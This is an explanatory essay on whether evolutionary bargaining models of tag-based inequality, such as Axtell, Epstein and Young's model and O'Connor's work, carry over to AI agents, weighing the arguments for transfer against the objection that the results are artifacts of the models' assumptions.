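# Whether evolutionary bargaining models of label-based inequality apply to engineered AI agents

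## The bargaining model in which arbitrary labels produce unequal shares

Evolutionary bargaining models are part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. They describe how customs for dividing things arise, such as what share of a harvest a tenant farmer keeps or who gives way when two parties claim the same property. Older bargaining theory was mostly about which agreement two perfectly rational parties ought to reach. An evolutionary model instead has a population of much simpler agents that meet in pairs, remember some of what happened to them and adjust their demands. The modeller observes which division, if any, becomes customary.

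In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) gave each simulated agent a visible tag that had no bearing on its ability or on what it stood to gain. In some runs, agents with one tag still came to take 70 percent whenever they met agents with the other tag, who settled for 30, and the pattern sustained itself. The simulation included no prejudice or force. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) classifies the model as an economic theory of discrimination and describes its unequal outcomes as "metastable", meaning that they last but not forever.

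AI agents are systems built on large language models that act over several steps, often with tools and a record of past events. Like the simulated agents, they can bargain with one another and carry visible labels, such as the name of the company that made them. Whether labels could come to divide them as they divided the simulated population depends on how closely they resemble the model's agents, so the details of the model's rules matter.

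### The Nash demand game

The agents play a game that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Two players each demand a share of a resource without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole resource, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get a fallback payoff, which game theorists call the disagreement point. Axtell and colleagues set the fallback at zero and allow only demands of 30 percent (Low), 50 percent (Middle) and 70 percent (High). In the table below, the row player's payoff is listed first in each cell.

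| | Other demands Low (30) | Other demands Middle (50) | Other demands High (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand Low (30)** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Demand Middle (50)** | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Demand High (70)** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Low is the safe demand because it is compatible with any demand the other player makes. Middle fails only against High, while High succeeds only against Low. If both players demand Low, 40 percent of the resource goes unclaimed.

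A player's best reply is the demand with the highest expected payoff, given what the player expects the other to demand. If the player is certain the other will demand High, the best reply is Low. The best reply to a certain demand of Middle is Middle, and to a certain demand of Low it is High. Three pairs of demands are therefore stable, meaning neither player gains by changing its demand alone: 30 with 70, 50 with 50, and 70 with 30. Each pair uses up the whole resource. The payoffs alone do not determine which pair two strangers will reach. Axtell and colleagues find the existing theories for picking one in advance uncompelling, so they let the agents' history determine the outcome.

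### How the agents learn

The learning process comes from *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993) by the economist H. Peyton Young, one of the three people who built the tag model. In each period, the computer draws N/2 pairs at random from a population of N agents, so an agent plays once per period on average, though some play more often and some don't play at all.

Each agent remembers what its last m opponents demanded, but not who they were or how much it earned. It treats the frequencies in its memory as probabilities, so if four of its last ten opponents demanded High, it estimates a 40 percent chance that the next one will. These probabilities and the payoffs in the table determine the expected payoff of each demand.

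- Low earns 30, whatever the other player does.
- Middle earns 50 times the remembered share of opponents who demanded Low or Middle.
- High earns 70 times the remembered share of opponents who demanded Low.

With probability 1 − ε the agent makes the demand with the highest expected payoff, choosing at random if there is a tie. With probability ε it picks one of the three demands at random, which can represent an error, an experiment or imitation of others. A random pick is the best reply a third of the time, so at ε = 0.2 an agent departs from its best reply in roughly 13 percent of its games.

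Modellers call this behaviour myopic learning. The agent responds to remembered encounters and does not plan for how its current demand will affect later ones. When it gives way to a High demand, it does not consider that this teaches its opponent to demand High again, and it would never accept temporary losses to try to change what others expect.

Suppose that half the agents carry a dark tag and half carry a light one. Each agent now records its opponent's tag along with the demand, which in effect gives it two memories, one of encounters with dark agents and one of encounters with light ones. It replies to the dark memory when it meets a dark agent and to the light memory when it meets a light one. Choosing a different demand depending on the other agent's tag is called type-conditioning. The tags have no other effect, and dark and light agents follow the same rule with the same memory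 length and error rate.

The rule can lead two agents to make unequal demands. For example, a light agent with a memory of ten recalls that dark opponents demanded High seven times, Middle twice and Low once. Low would earn it 30. Middle would earn 50 × 0.3 = 15, because only three of the ten remembered demands are compatible with Middle, and High would earn 70 × 0.1 = 7, so the light agent demands 30. Its dark opponent recalls eight Lows, one Middle and one High from light opponents. Low would again earn 30, Middle would earn 50 × 0.9 = 45, and High would earn 70 × 0.8 = 56, so the dark agent demands 70.

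The two demands are compatible, so both agents get what they asked for. The light agent then adds one more High to its memory of dark opponents, and the dark agent adds one more Low to its memory of light ones. These additions strengthen the expectations that produced the outcome. Neither agent made a mistake, given what it remembers. The same light agent may well demand 50 from the next light agent it meets, because it then consults its memory of light opponents.

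### Conventions, and why inequality needs a tag

When expectations and demands confirm each other across a whole population, they form a convention, which each agent does best to follow as long as it expects the others to. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, similarly describes norms as behaviour that everyone follows and wants to follow as long as everyone else is expected to. The equity norm is the convention in which everyone demands half. In a discriminatory convention, agents with one tag regularly get more than agents with the other, as when dark agents demand 70 from light ones and light agents demand 30 from dark ones.

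Without tags, no stable unequal convention forms. Axtell and colleagues show that the equity norm is then the only state in which memories and best replies stay unchanged once errors are removed. This is because a split of 70 and 30 requires the two players to know who should take which part. Without visible differences, all agents draw opponents from the same pool and base their expectations on the same mix of past demands. If they all remembered mostly Highs, they would all demand Low. Their memories would then fill with Lows, and they would all start to demand High.

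Without tags, the population can enter a state that Axtell and colleagues call fractious, in which some agents demand High, others Low, and hardly any Middle. An agent that remembers no Middle demands expects High to earn 70 times the share of Lows in its memory and Middle only 50 times that share, so it never prefers Middle. Only random errors can bring Middle demands back into its memory. In one simulated population in this state, the average share per agent was about a quarter of the resource, about half of what the equity norm would have given, because many pairs demanded too much and others too little. This inefficient state can last a long time, but it has no classes, and individual agents drift between aggressive and passive demands as their memories change. From a different start, the same model with 100 agents, a memory of ten and ε = 0.2 reached the equity norm within 80 periods.

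A tag supplies the missing signal about who takes which role. It works even though it carries no information about the agents, as long as both sides have past experience that links the tag to those roles.

### The tipping shares

Conventions hold as long as errors stay scattered. The point at which they give way follows from the payoff table. Take an agent that earns x under a convention and could secure a smaller amount y by conceding. If a share q of its remembered opponents made a demand that leaves no room for x, then holding out earns x × (1 − q) and conceding earns y. Conceding becomes the best reply when

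q > (x − y) / x.

Under the equity norm, each agent demands Middle, a share of 50, and its safe alternative is Low, a share of 30. Opponents who err demand High, and an agent switches from Middle to Low when more than (50 − 30)/50 = 2/5 of the demands in its memory are High. With a memory of 20 demands, eight Highs make Middle and Low equally good, and a ninth makes Low better.

In the 70/30 convention, the agents who get 70 stop demanding it if the yielding side asks for half often enough. A High demand earns nothing against a Middle demand, so an upper agent expects 70 × (1 − q) from demanding High, where q is the share of Middle demands among those it remembers from the yielding side. Demanding Middle would earn it 50. It therefore switches to Middle when q exceeds (70 − 50)/70 = 2/7, which takes at least six Middle demands in a memory of 20.

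An agent who concedes gives up 20 points in both cases, but the upper agent risks losing 70 in every clash and an agent under the equity norm risks only 50, so the upper agent is quicker to back down. The same reasoning applies to other divisions. With demands of 40 and 60, the tipping shares are 1/5 for leaving equity and 1/6 for leaving the unequal split. The gap is smaller, but leaving equity still takes a larger share of deviating agents. In *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) derive a general formula for the smallest share of deviating agents that moves a population from one bargaining convention to another, and for the Nash demand game it reduces to these fractions.

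A convention ends only when agents on both sides change their demands, so one agent backing down is not enough. Suppose that many light agents have left the equity norm and now demand Low from dark ones. Dark agents keep asking for half until more than 5/7 of their remembered demands from light agents are Low. Above that share, High becomes their best reply because its expected payoff exceeds the 50 they are getting. In the opposite direction, suppose that many dark agents have stopped demanding 70 and now ask for half. Light agents keep yielding until more than 3/5 of their remembered demands from dark agents are Middle, because below that share asking for half has an expected payoff of less than the 30 they can be sure of. At both steps, then, moving from inequality to equity takes a smaller disturbance than moving from equity to inequality.

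Agents can also leave each convention in other ways, but these take more errors. A light agent could switch to demanding High if dark agents' mistaken demands for Low filled more than 3/7 of its memory. Under the equity norm, an agent switches to High only if mistaken demands for Low fill more than 5/7 of its memory.

### Why equity wins in the long run while inequality lasts

The difference between 2/5 and 2/7 determines the model's long-run behaviour. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), Young proved that when agents make mistakes very rarely, a population typically spends almost all of its time, over a long enough run, in one convention. He called that convention stochastically stable. It is the one that takes the fewest errors in total to reach from all the others.

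In the tag model, meetings between dark and light agents have three conventions, which are equity, 70 for the dark agents, and 70 for the light agents. Reaching equity from both unequal conventions takes errors amounting to 2/7 + 2/7 of a memory, or 20/35. Reaching the convention that favours the dark agents takes 2/5 from equity, plus 2/7 to move from the convention that favours the light agents to equity, for a total of 24/35. The total for the convention that favours the light agents is the same. Equity has the smallest total, so it is stochastically stable. Axtell and colleagues state that equity prevails in the long run, both between the groups and within them, when memories are long and populations are large relative to memory length.

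This agrees with the older Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. Here 50 × 50 = 2,500 is larger than 70 × 30 = 2,100. This agreement depends on the groups being the same size. In the model of Naidu and colleagues, where agents deviate only towards terms that would benefit them, the long-run division shifts in favour of the smaller group, because a small group is more likely to reach the critical share of simultaneous deviations by chance.

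Stochastic stability describes an average over a very long time, so it is a poor guide to any particular few hundred periods. Undoing an unequal convention takes fewer errors than undoing equity, but it still takes many, close together and concentrated on the right agents. In a settled 70/30 convention with the population size and error rate that Axtell and colleagues used, with m = 20 and ε = 0.2, a light agent demands Middle by mistake with probability ε/3, or one in fifteen. The chance that a given dark agent finds six or more mistaken Middles among the last 20 demands it remembers from light agents is about 0.15 percent. The chance that an agent under the equity norm finds nine or more mistaken Highs is about two in a million. Equity's advantage is the difference between these chances, a factor of several hundred. But even at the larger figure, none of the 50 dark agents is backing down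 at most moments. When one does, the other 49 keep demanding 70, so the light agents still remember mostly Highs and keep demanding Low, and those Lows soon replace the Middles in the conceding agent's memory.

An unequal convention therefore lasts a very long time before errors undo it, even though it is not stochastically stable. Axtell and colleagues found that such waiting times grow exponentially with memory length and population size.

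### The published runs

Axtell and colleagues illustrate the tag model with single simulations that differ only in their random starting memories. Each has 100 agents, 50 per tag, with a memory of 20 and ε = 0.2.

| Periods elapsed | Between dark and light | Among the dark | Among the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | near equity | near equity | near equity |
| 150 | near equity | near equity | fractious |
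| 225 | dark take 70, light take 30 | equity | equity |
| 260 | dark dominate light | equity | fractious |

An agent plays once per period on average and meets the other tag about half the time, so the class split in the third run formed after roughly 110 bargains per agent with the other group. Most agents kept splitting evenly within their own group. Ignoring errors, a dark agent in that population would earn about 60 per bargain on average and a light agent about 40, although they differ only in their tags.

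The three describe the last run, which interested them most, as "a divided underclass oppressed by a unified elite". The light agents yield to the dark ones and also fail to coordinate among themselves, since two High demands are incompatible and two Low demands leave part of the resource unclaimed. Every agent plays its best reply nearly all the time, yet the population does far worse than it could. Because agents keep separate memories of encounters within their group and between groups, a group can have a fair custom among its own members and an unfair one with outsiders.

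These four runs show that the unequal outcome can occur from random starting memories, but not how often it does. Later work suggests that it may be rare. Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues (2011), in *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, rebuilt the simulation from the published description and checked the decision rule with Axtell. With the published settings of 100 agents and a memory of 20, they report that segregation "never emerged". Some of their simulations produced a split by tag only after they reduced the population to 20 agents and the memory to five, with ε = 0.05. They still regard their findings as consistent with the original, in the sense that the same kinds of outcome exist.

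The payoffs suggest a reason for this scarcity. If an agent's starting memory holds the three demands in equal proportions, Low earns 30, Middle earns 33.3 and High earns 23.3, so the agent demands Middle. When long memories are filled at random, most agents start with proportions fairly close to equal, so most begin by demanding Middle and the population moves towards equity. Short memories leave more agents with lopsided starting experiences, which gives tags more chance to produce unequal shares. Different starting points may also explain part of the disagreement. For their population without tags, Axtell and colleagues describe a start scattered around the mixture at which an agent is indifferent between all three demands. That mixture is 40 percent High, about 43 percent Low and about 17 percent Middle, which is much less favourable to equity than equal thirds. For the runs with tags,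 they say only that the initial conditions were random.

Poza and colleagues also tried a decision rule in which agents replied to the most frequent demand in memory and ignored the rest. Segregation then appeared much more often than under the original rule. One reason is that an agent now abandons a convention only when another demand becomes the most common one it remembers. The tipping share is therefore roughly half its memory whether it is leaving equity or a 70/30 split, and equity loses the advantage it had under the original rule. Random starting memories also stop favouring Middle, since each of the three demands is equally likely to be the most frequent.

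A further reworking, Weisbuch's (2017) *Persistence of discrimination*, changed what the agents remember. Each agent kept a running score of what every demand had earned it, with old earnings fading, and chose higher-scoring demands more often. The 70/30 split between tags was a stable state in this version, whereas in the original it drifts very slowly towards equity. But the population reached the split only when one group started out already inclined to demand High, and never from unbiased random starts. Weisbuch also never observed a fractious state, and he suspects that the one in the original is a product of its constant error rate. He interprets his results to mean that bargaining with memory can strengthen and preserve discrimination between tagged groups once an outside event, such as a war or invasion, has set it off, but does not create discrimination from nothing.

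In all three versions, a split by tag sustains itself once most agents expect it. It is much less certain how easily such a split arises from a neutral start, which depends on the length of the agents' memory, their starting experiences and the exact decision rule. Comparing the model with real agents therefore requires knowing where their first expectations come from as well as how they learn.

### What the result assumes

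The mechanism needs four assumptions, and each could fail for an AI agent.

Agents in the model meet at random, so those with the same tag face much the same mixture of opponents. An agent never gets to know a particular opponent and can judge it only by its tag. Axtell and colleagues note that memory plays no essential role in models where agents keep meeting the same neighbours.

Agents also learn myopically from past encounters, choosing the best reply to what earlier opponents demanded without considering later rounds. An agent that starts with a fixed view of what is fair, or one willing to refuse a bad offer to change expectations, does not follow this rule.

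Each agent can see the other's tag, which is unrelated to ability, needs or behaviour, and no agent can change or hide its own. If agents cannot see the tags, the two memories merge into one and equity is again the only convention.

Finally, the same agents play for a long time and keep their memories throughout. In the published run, the class split took a couple of hundred periods to form, and its persistence depends on the agents' memories not being cleared from outside.

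## The case that the result carries over to AI agents

Axtell and colleagues built one simulation with one learning rule. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, has since argued that unequal conventions can arise under much weaker conditions. Her book *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) explores several related models, and *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022) reduces their requirements to three: individuals recognise social categories, base their behaviour on them, and learn to take actions that benefit themselves. She argues that most social groups meet these conditions, so their dynamics will keep pushing towards inequity.

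O'Connor writes about gender, race and caste, but none of her conditions involves human psychology, such as prejudice or group loyalty. A program would meet every condition if it read the label on its counterpart, made different demands depending on the label and shifted toward the demands that worked best for it. If the conditions are enough to produce inequity among people, it is hard to see why they would not be enough among programs. This main argument for transfer is an inference from O'Connor's list, since her own conclusions are about human societies.

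O'Connor argues in *Modeling Minimal Conditions for Inequity* (2017) that a model with only three possible demands does not need to resemble real agents, human or artificial, to be informative. Such a model shows that a few common factors are enough to generate inequity, whether or not those factors caused any actual case. O'Connor thinks this matters most to people who want to intervene, because they need to know what would keep producing inequity after they had removed its current causes. Applied to AI, the argument is that agents could still settle into unequal terms by label even if a developer removed all prejudice from their training data.

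The list should also include the condition that disadvantaged agents cannot change their labels. O'Connor's survey describes a model by Popa and colleagues in which agents can change theirs. Agents with low payoffs then move to the group with higher payoffs, so unfair conventions cannot last.

### Other ways of learning

In place of best replies to memory, O'Connor's book mostly uses imitation. Watkins and Smead (2020), in their review of *The Origins of Unfairness*, give the rule, which game theorists call the replicator dynamics:

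new share of a strategy = old share × (the strategy's average payoff / the population's average payoff).

O'Connor works through an example in her lecture slides, *Dynamics of Inequity*. A resource is worth 10, and 20 percent of the population demand 4, 50 percent demand 5 and 30 percent demand 6. These demands earn 4, 3.5 and 1.2 on average, against a population average of 2.91. After one round of imitation, the shares are about 27, 60 and 12 percent. The aggressive demand is dying out, and the population is heading towards an even split.

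With two tagged groups, each agent copies only members of its own group, and its strategy can include one demand for insiders and another for outsiders. In the 30/50/70 game again, consider the case where 60 percent of dark agents demand High from light ones, 30 percent Middle and 10 percent Low, while 60 percent of light agents demand Low from dark ones, 30 percent Middle and 10 percent High. Among the light agents, Low earns 30, Middle 20 and High 7, so imitation raises the share demanding Low from 60 to 73 percent. Among the dark agents, Middle at first earns 45 and High 42, but once 73 percent of light agents demand Low, High earns 51 and Middle only 49. The dark agents then copy those who demand High, which gives the light agents even more reason to demand Low, and the population ends up with dark agents getting 70 and light agents 30 when they meet.

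That example began with a lopsided population. Models differ in how often inequality emerges from less lopsided ones. O'Connor acknowledges that the groups in the simulation by Axtell and colleagues most often reached the fair split, but she reports that the basic model in her own book is very likely to evolve to unfair outcomes under many reasonable conditions.

Differences between the groups make unfair outcomes more likely. O'Connor and Justin Bruner gave one group a higher disagreement point, meaning it received more when bargaining failed, and that group tended to end up demanding High. If an agent is holding out for x, could safely get y, and receives d when bargaining fails, it gives in once the share of incompatible demands in its memory exceeds (x − y) / (x − d). A higher d raises this threshold, so the agent holds out longer. When d is zero, the threshold is the tipping share for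 the original game. The table shows what happens when d is 20 instead.

| The agent's switch | Remembered demands that trigger it | Share needed, fallback 0 | Share needed, fallback 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50 down to 30 | High | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| From 70 down to 50 | Middle | 2/7 | 2/5 |
| From 30 up to 50 | Middle | 3/5 | 1/3 |

The agent with the better fallback is slower to back down from a good position and quicker to leave a bad one. AI agents could easily have unequal fallbacks, since a purchasing agent with several other suppliers loses little when one deal falls through. In a model by LaCroix and O'Connor, a few powerful members were enough to get their whole group better terms, because opponents applied what they had learned from those members to everyone with the same tag. In another version, from O'Connor's book, a group that bargains well has a better fallback later, and one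 group always ended up persistently ahead.

Group size can have a similar effect. Members of a small group meet outsiders more often than members of a large group do, so they learn to deal with outsiders sooner. At first they often learn to make safe, low demands, and the larger group then learns to take advantage. O'Connor and her colleagues looked for this effect among human participants. In a post for Oxford University Press (2020), she reports that the smaller groups earned significantly less on average, but she calls the study small and not definitive.

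Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to repeat actions that have earned rewards, would be the most useful test for AI because engineers use it to train many AI systems, but the evidence here is more limited. Oliveira (2023), in *The emergence of social inequality*, placed 120 simulated agents in a ring, each bargaining with its two neighbours over a pie of ten slices. Each agent tracked the approximate average return from each possible demand and usually chose the best one, experimenting less over time. The agents started with equal stakes. After 3,000 rounds they were using about 98 percent of the resources, but most ended with between 0.4 and 1.5 times their starting stake.

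Oliveira's agents, however, had no labels and had to make the same demand of both neighbours. They met O'Connor's learning condition but neither of the other two, and which individuals ended up worse off depended on their histories. Weisbuch's agents carried tags and learned from their earnings, but they reached the 70/30 split only from a lopsided start.

### How much the agreement between models proves

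The unequal split appears in so many models largely because the payoffs make it stable, so almost any rule that moves tagged agents towards demands with higher payoffs can settle there. This supports the case that the result carries over to AI agents, because the unequal convention does not depend on one particular way of learning. But for the same reason, each new learning rule that produces the split adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

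The learning rule determines how many starting points lead to inequality and how long the inequality lasts. The models disagree on both, and O'Connor's results differ from Weisbuch's, for example. The tagged models also share assumptions besides the game, such as tags that cannot change and agents that respond to past payoffs without planning ahead. Agreement across learning rules is not evidence about what happens when one of those shared assumptions fails.

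Watkins and Smead distinguish three kinds of explanation that such a model might offer. A how-possibly explanation shows that some process could produce an outcome. A how-plausibly explanation also requires the conditions to be realistic, and a how-minimally explanation identifies the least that the outcome needs. They think O'Connor's account of group size is a fascinating how-possibly explanation that she oversells as the other two kinds. The smaller group's disadvantage depends on the particular payoffs and learning rule, and in some bargaining games with slightly different payoffs the smaller group systematically does better. They find power and historical precedent more plausible causes of most real inequality.

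The models also give a good explanation of how unequal conventions could arise among AI agents. Showing that this explanation is plausible would require evidence about the payoffs real agents face and how they learn.

### Learning algorithms in a hiring market

Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, come closer to engineered agents. They observe that research on unfair algorithms usually traces discrimination to an initial inequality, such as less training data for one group. They remove all such differences from a hiring-market model and examine whether unequal wages can still be an equilibrium.

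Firms and candidates meet at random, and each pair bargains over a surplus of 1. A coin flip decides who makes the first offer. If the other party refuses, either of them can walk away, which costs both an amount τ and returns them to the market. Otherwise they swap roles and the surplus shrinks by a factor δ. Kamp and Fish prove that when τ is no greater than δ²/(1 + δ), there are equilibria in which one type of candidate earns more than another, although every candidate is equally productive. The wage gap can be as large as

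(δ − τ) / (1 − τp),

where p is the chance that a firm meets the better-paid type. With δ = 0.9, τ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the better-paid candidates in the most unequal case keep about 90 percent of the surplus and the others about 6 percent. Threats hold the gap in place. Each agent accepts its terms because refusing would bring worse ones in the next round, and the threats are credible because all the agents agree on what each of them could get elsewhere.

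This proves that an unequal market can sustain itself, but not that agents would reach one. To study learning, Kamp and Fish use a simpler game with one proposer, one responder, a fixed number of rounds and no option to walk away. In each round, one player makes an offer while the other names the lowest offer it would accept. If the offer is too low, they swap roles for the next round. If they never agree, both get nothing.

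Both players learn with the Follow the Regularized Leader algorithm. After each play of the game, a player calculates what every strategy on a grid would have earned against all of its opponent's past moves. It subtracts a penalty from each total for departing from a fixed reference strategy, then picks the strategy with the highest result. This is close to best reply to memory, except that the player never discards any of its opponent's past moves.

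In the one-round game, under mild restrictions on the settings, the players always settle on a split. The responder's share is the lowest of three numbers fixed before play begins: the proposer's opening offer, the responder's opening threshold and the responder's reference threshold. If these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the responder ends up with 0.3 permanently. A responder does better by accepting any positive offer than by getting nothing, so a low starting number tends to persist.

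With two rounds, the starting strategies can matter even more. Kamp and Fish give an example in which a firm begins by offering half to each of two candidates. One candidate starts out willing to accept almost nothing and to offer the firm everything in the second round. The other starts by insisting on nearly everything and offering the firm very little. On a grid of 20 steps, the first candidate ends up with 5 percent and the second with 95 percent, even though the firm and both candidates use the same algorithm and are equally entitled to the surplus. In simulations over a range of other starting strategies, every pair reached an equilibrium within 300 steps, usually an unequal one.

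These are simple learners, not language models, and the learning result does not involve tags or a population. The candidates who fare badly do so because of their own starting strategies, not their membership in a group. The algorithm also learns what every alternative would have earned, which negotiators rarely find out. Kamp and Fish prove that over time it does about as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight, but their proof uses a different penalty setting from their convergence results.

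The paper answers the objection that a careful designer could simply choose better starting values. It argues that real designers seldom control the whole system, and that an agent's opening offer may depend on its information about alternatives, its aggressiveness and its past bargaining. This is probably the paper's most useful argument for transfer, because it gives a reason to expect that agents from different sources will start with different values, which the split in Weisbuch's model required.

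### The weak claim and the strong claim

The claim that unequal conventions are possible among deployed AI agents, and would be stable once present, is weaker than the claim that they will arise spontaneously. The evidence for the two differs a great deal.

The weak claim follows fairly directly from the payoffs, if the agents respond to what they earn. Suppose a company releases a new agent into a market where agents with its label customarily get 30 from agents with another label. The new agent earns more by accepting 30 than by insisting on half, so a company that tunes it to maximise earnings will teach it to accept 30, perhaps without noticing that a convention exists. O'Connor makes the same point about people. Disadvantaged individuals do best by demanding Low, so she doubts that moral education or anti-bias training would achieve much unless a significant number of people also changed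 their demands.

O'Connor comes closest to claiming that deployed AI agents will sort themselves into unequal groups, but her claim is about human societies. In a 2021 interview with UC Irvine, *The Origins of Unfairness*, she says that models with social categories typically end with one group getting more. In her lecture slides, she calls inequity "the more likely cultural evolutionary outcome". Kamp and Fish do write about algorithms, but they claim only that learning algorithms could converge to unequal outcomes.

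O'Connor's book has also been reviewed on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post, *Book Review—The Origins of Unfairness*, describes the book as being about "the cultural evolutionary game theory of gender". The reviewer shared it because they thought the site's readers would probably like game theory. The post does not apply the models to AI agents.

Anyone defending the strong claim would also have to predict which label the agents would divide along. An AI agent can carry several at once, such as its developer, its model version and the client it works for. Watkins and Smead studied this problem in a simpler game, in which two players do well only if they take different roles and one role pays three times as much as the other. They let strategies based on two genders compete with strategies based on three eye colours. In 1,000 simulations, 61.1 percent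 of the populations came to coordinate by eye colour and 38.9 percent by gender. Two random agents have different eye colours two times in three, so eye colour can determine who takes which role more often than gender can.

When Watkins and Smead added height, on which no two individuals were equal, the populations divided by gender in 29.6 percent of runs, by eye colour in 45 percent and by height in 25.3 percent. Populations divided by height least often, even though it would settle the roles in every meeting. The two-way distinction sometimes prevailed despite being less efficient, which they attribute to its greater prominence at the start. For AI agents, that prominence would depend partly on which labels their designers chose to display.

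## The case that the result depends on assumptions AI agents do not meet

The opposing view, the artifact objection, is that the unequal outcomes come from modelling assumptions that AI agents do not meet.

1. In the models, unequal shares by label need agents that meet at random, learn myopically from past encounters, carry visible and arbitrary tags that they cannot change, and play for a long time without interruption.
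2. Engineered AI agents lack one or more of these features.
3. Therefore the models do not predict inequality by label among AI agents.

No one seems to have published the whole argument that AI agents do not meet the models' assumptions. Its parts come from several authors, some of whom built or defend the models.

Epstein (1999), who helped develop the tag model, describes agent-based models as having no central, "top-down" control over individual behaviour. Earlier interactions can shape what an agent does, but no authority controls the agents from the outset. AI agents do have such authorities, because a developer trains them and a client writes their instructions. A developer could, for example, try to build agents that always ask for half. Epstein was describing a modelling method, so applying his point to AI agents is an inference.

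*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) calls it a key challenge to work out how AI agents differ strategically from people and whether economists need new equilibrium concepts for them. AI agents may be able to commit and coordinate in ways people cannot, and may choose their moves by predicting what other AI agents will do. People may also reprogram the agents' preferences. An agent that can predict its opponent directly has less use for a memory of past opponents, and reprogramming could interrupt a convention before it settles.

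Axtell and colleagues acknowledge the role of random matching in their own model, and O'Connor acknowledges the role of fixed tags in hers. She also reports that unfair conventions are less likely to evolve when agents often misread one another's tags.

Doubts about the psychology of AI agents can also count in favour of evolutionary models. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses evolutionary rather than classical game theory because classical theory implicitly assumes that every player has beliefs and desires, and the author thinks this assumption cannot extend to interactions between people and AI. An agent in the tag model needs only a memory and a rule for responding to it, which is much less than classical theory assumes.

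### What follows if an assumption fails

Saying that the unequal outcomes "need" these assumptions may mean only that Axtell and colleagues used them to derive the unequal split. In that case, their derivation fails if an assumption is missing, but the split could still arise in another way. Concluding that AI agents will not divide by label would require showing that no unequal split can form without the assumptions, and for most of them that is false.

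Unequal shares can arise without random matching. In *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity*, Weisbuch (2018) placed agents on a 33-by-33 grid where each bargained only with its four neighbours. The agents began with no overall preference for any demand. In one run, some regions settled on the even split, while in others agents who always demanded 70 were next to agents who always demanded 30. The agents had no tags, so this inequality was between individuals, not labelled groups.

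Discrimination does not require short-sighted agents either. The equilibria in Kamp and Fish's hiring market involve agents who look ahead, and *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* describes a model by Pęski and Szentes in which foresight sustains discrimination. Agents meet at random and can form profitable partnerships with anyone, but they turn down partners from the other group because they expect their own group to shun them later if they accept. A short-sighted agent would take the profitable partnership. The model covers who deals with whom, not how they divide the proceeds, and it works only if agents can learn something about each other's past dealings.

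Agents need long play only if they have to develop the unequal pattern themselves. An agent that starts out expecting 30 can demand 30 in its first bargain.

Visible tags are the assumption that comes closest to being strictly necessary, because without them agents cannot treat others differently based on type. Agents from one company might still earn less than others, perhaps because they negotiate badly, but there would be no convention about how to treat them.

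The objection therefore does not settle whether AI agents will end up with unequal shares, but it still has some force. If AI agents break an assumption the tag model relies on, the model no longer gives a reason to expect unequal shares among them. Anyone who still expected inequality would have to identify another way it could arise and defend the assumptions behind that explanation.

### An artifact in experiments with language models

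In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested a related suspicion about societies of language-model agents. Earlier experiments had found that these agents favour their own group even when its name is meaningless. In the published experiments of this kind that Chen could find, the agent divided points between two others and could keep none, so being generous did not reduce its own points.

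Chen put eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups, had them divide points for ten rounds, and then gave each agent a series of single decisions. Some decisions copied the task in which the agent gave up nothing, while others let the agent keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points out of ten that went to the agent's own group minus those that went to the other group.

In the costless task, the label alone produced about 6.2 points of favouritism in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and ten rounds of shared history added almost nothing. When the agent could keep points, the label's effect fell to about 1.8 points and history added about 3.8. The label effect fell by two to seven points in all twelve models where it had been large in the costless task.

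Chen also changed the prompt piece by piece to see what caused the effect. With the original wording, over half of the replies gave all ten points to one side. Deleting a sentence that reminded the agent it would receive nothing reduced this share to 25 percent, and adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero.

So the label effect was largely an artifact, but favouritism remained without it. On most models, it came from what the agents had seen their groups do. The artifact objection to the bargaining models needs the same kind of test: changing one assumption, holding the others fixed and measuring how much inequality remains. Chen's agents gave points away rather than bargaining over them, so the experiment does not show what would happen in a Nash demand game.

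### Possible explanation and prediction

Other critics accept that the models produce inequality but argue that this shows only how the pattern could arise, not that it will. Predicting it in a particular population also requires evidence that the model's conditions hold there, that the population's actual starting point leads to the pattern, and that no stronger influence counteracts it. The prediction should also identify which label the inequality follows and which group comes out ahead.

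Watkins and Smead regard parts of O'Connor's account as only a how-possibly explanation, and they argue that her models assume much of what they are meant to explain. Her agents imitate members of their own group, so they must be able to tell the groups apart from the start. The models show how agents come to treat existing types differently, but not how the types arise. O'Connor acknowledges that her models do not fully explain this.

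She does sketch an answer for gender. A two-way division with equal numbers on each side is a convenient way to allocate roles, and sex already matters for reproduction. Watkins and Smead reply that if gender roles grew out of sex, the population had types to begin with. They also ask why convenience would lead to two types and not three or more.

In their simulations with gender, eye colour and height, anyone could imitate anyone else. Payoffs of 3 and 1 for the two roles imply that individuals who ignore all labels settle at an average of 0.75 each. Dividing roles by gender raises this average to about 1.38, by eye colour to about 1.58, and by height to 2. Yet populations did not always end up using the label with the highest average payoff.

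Knowing which label would work best is therefore not enough to predict which one a population will use. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* criticizes economic theory more broadly for explaining little about which groups suffer discrimination or why some traits become salient. Predicting which group will come out ahead also requires measuring the payoffs, since these help determine whether a small group gains or loses.

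A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* also calls the arguments in O'Connor's book "how possibly" arguments, and says they depend on how accurately her framework represents typical interactions. The reviewer nevertheless thinks the models "hit the mark" for gender and race. The two reviewers mostly agree about what kind of argument she offers but disagree about how realistic its conditions are.

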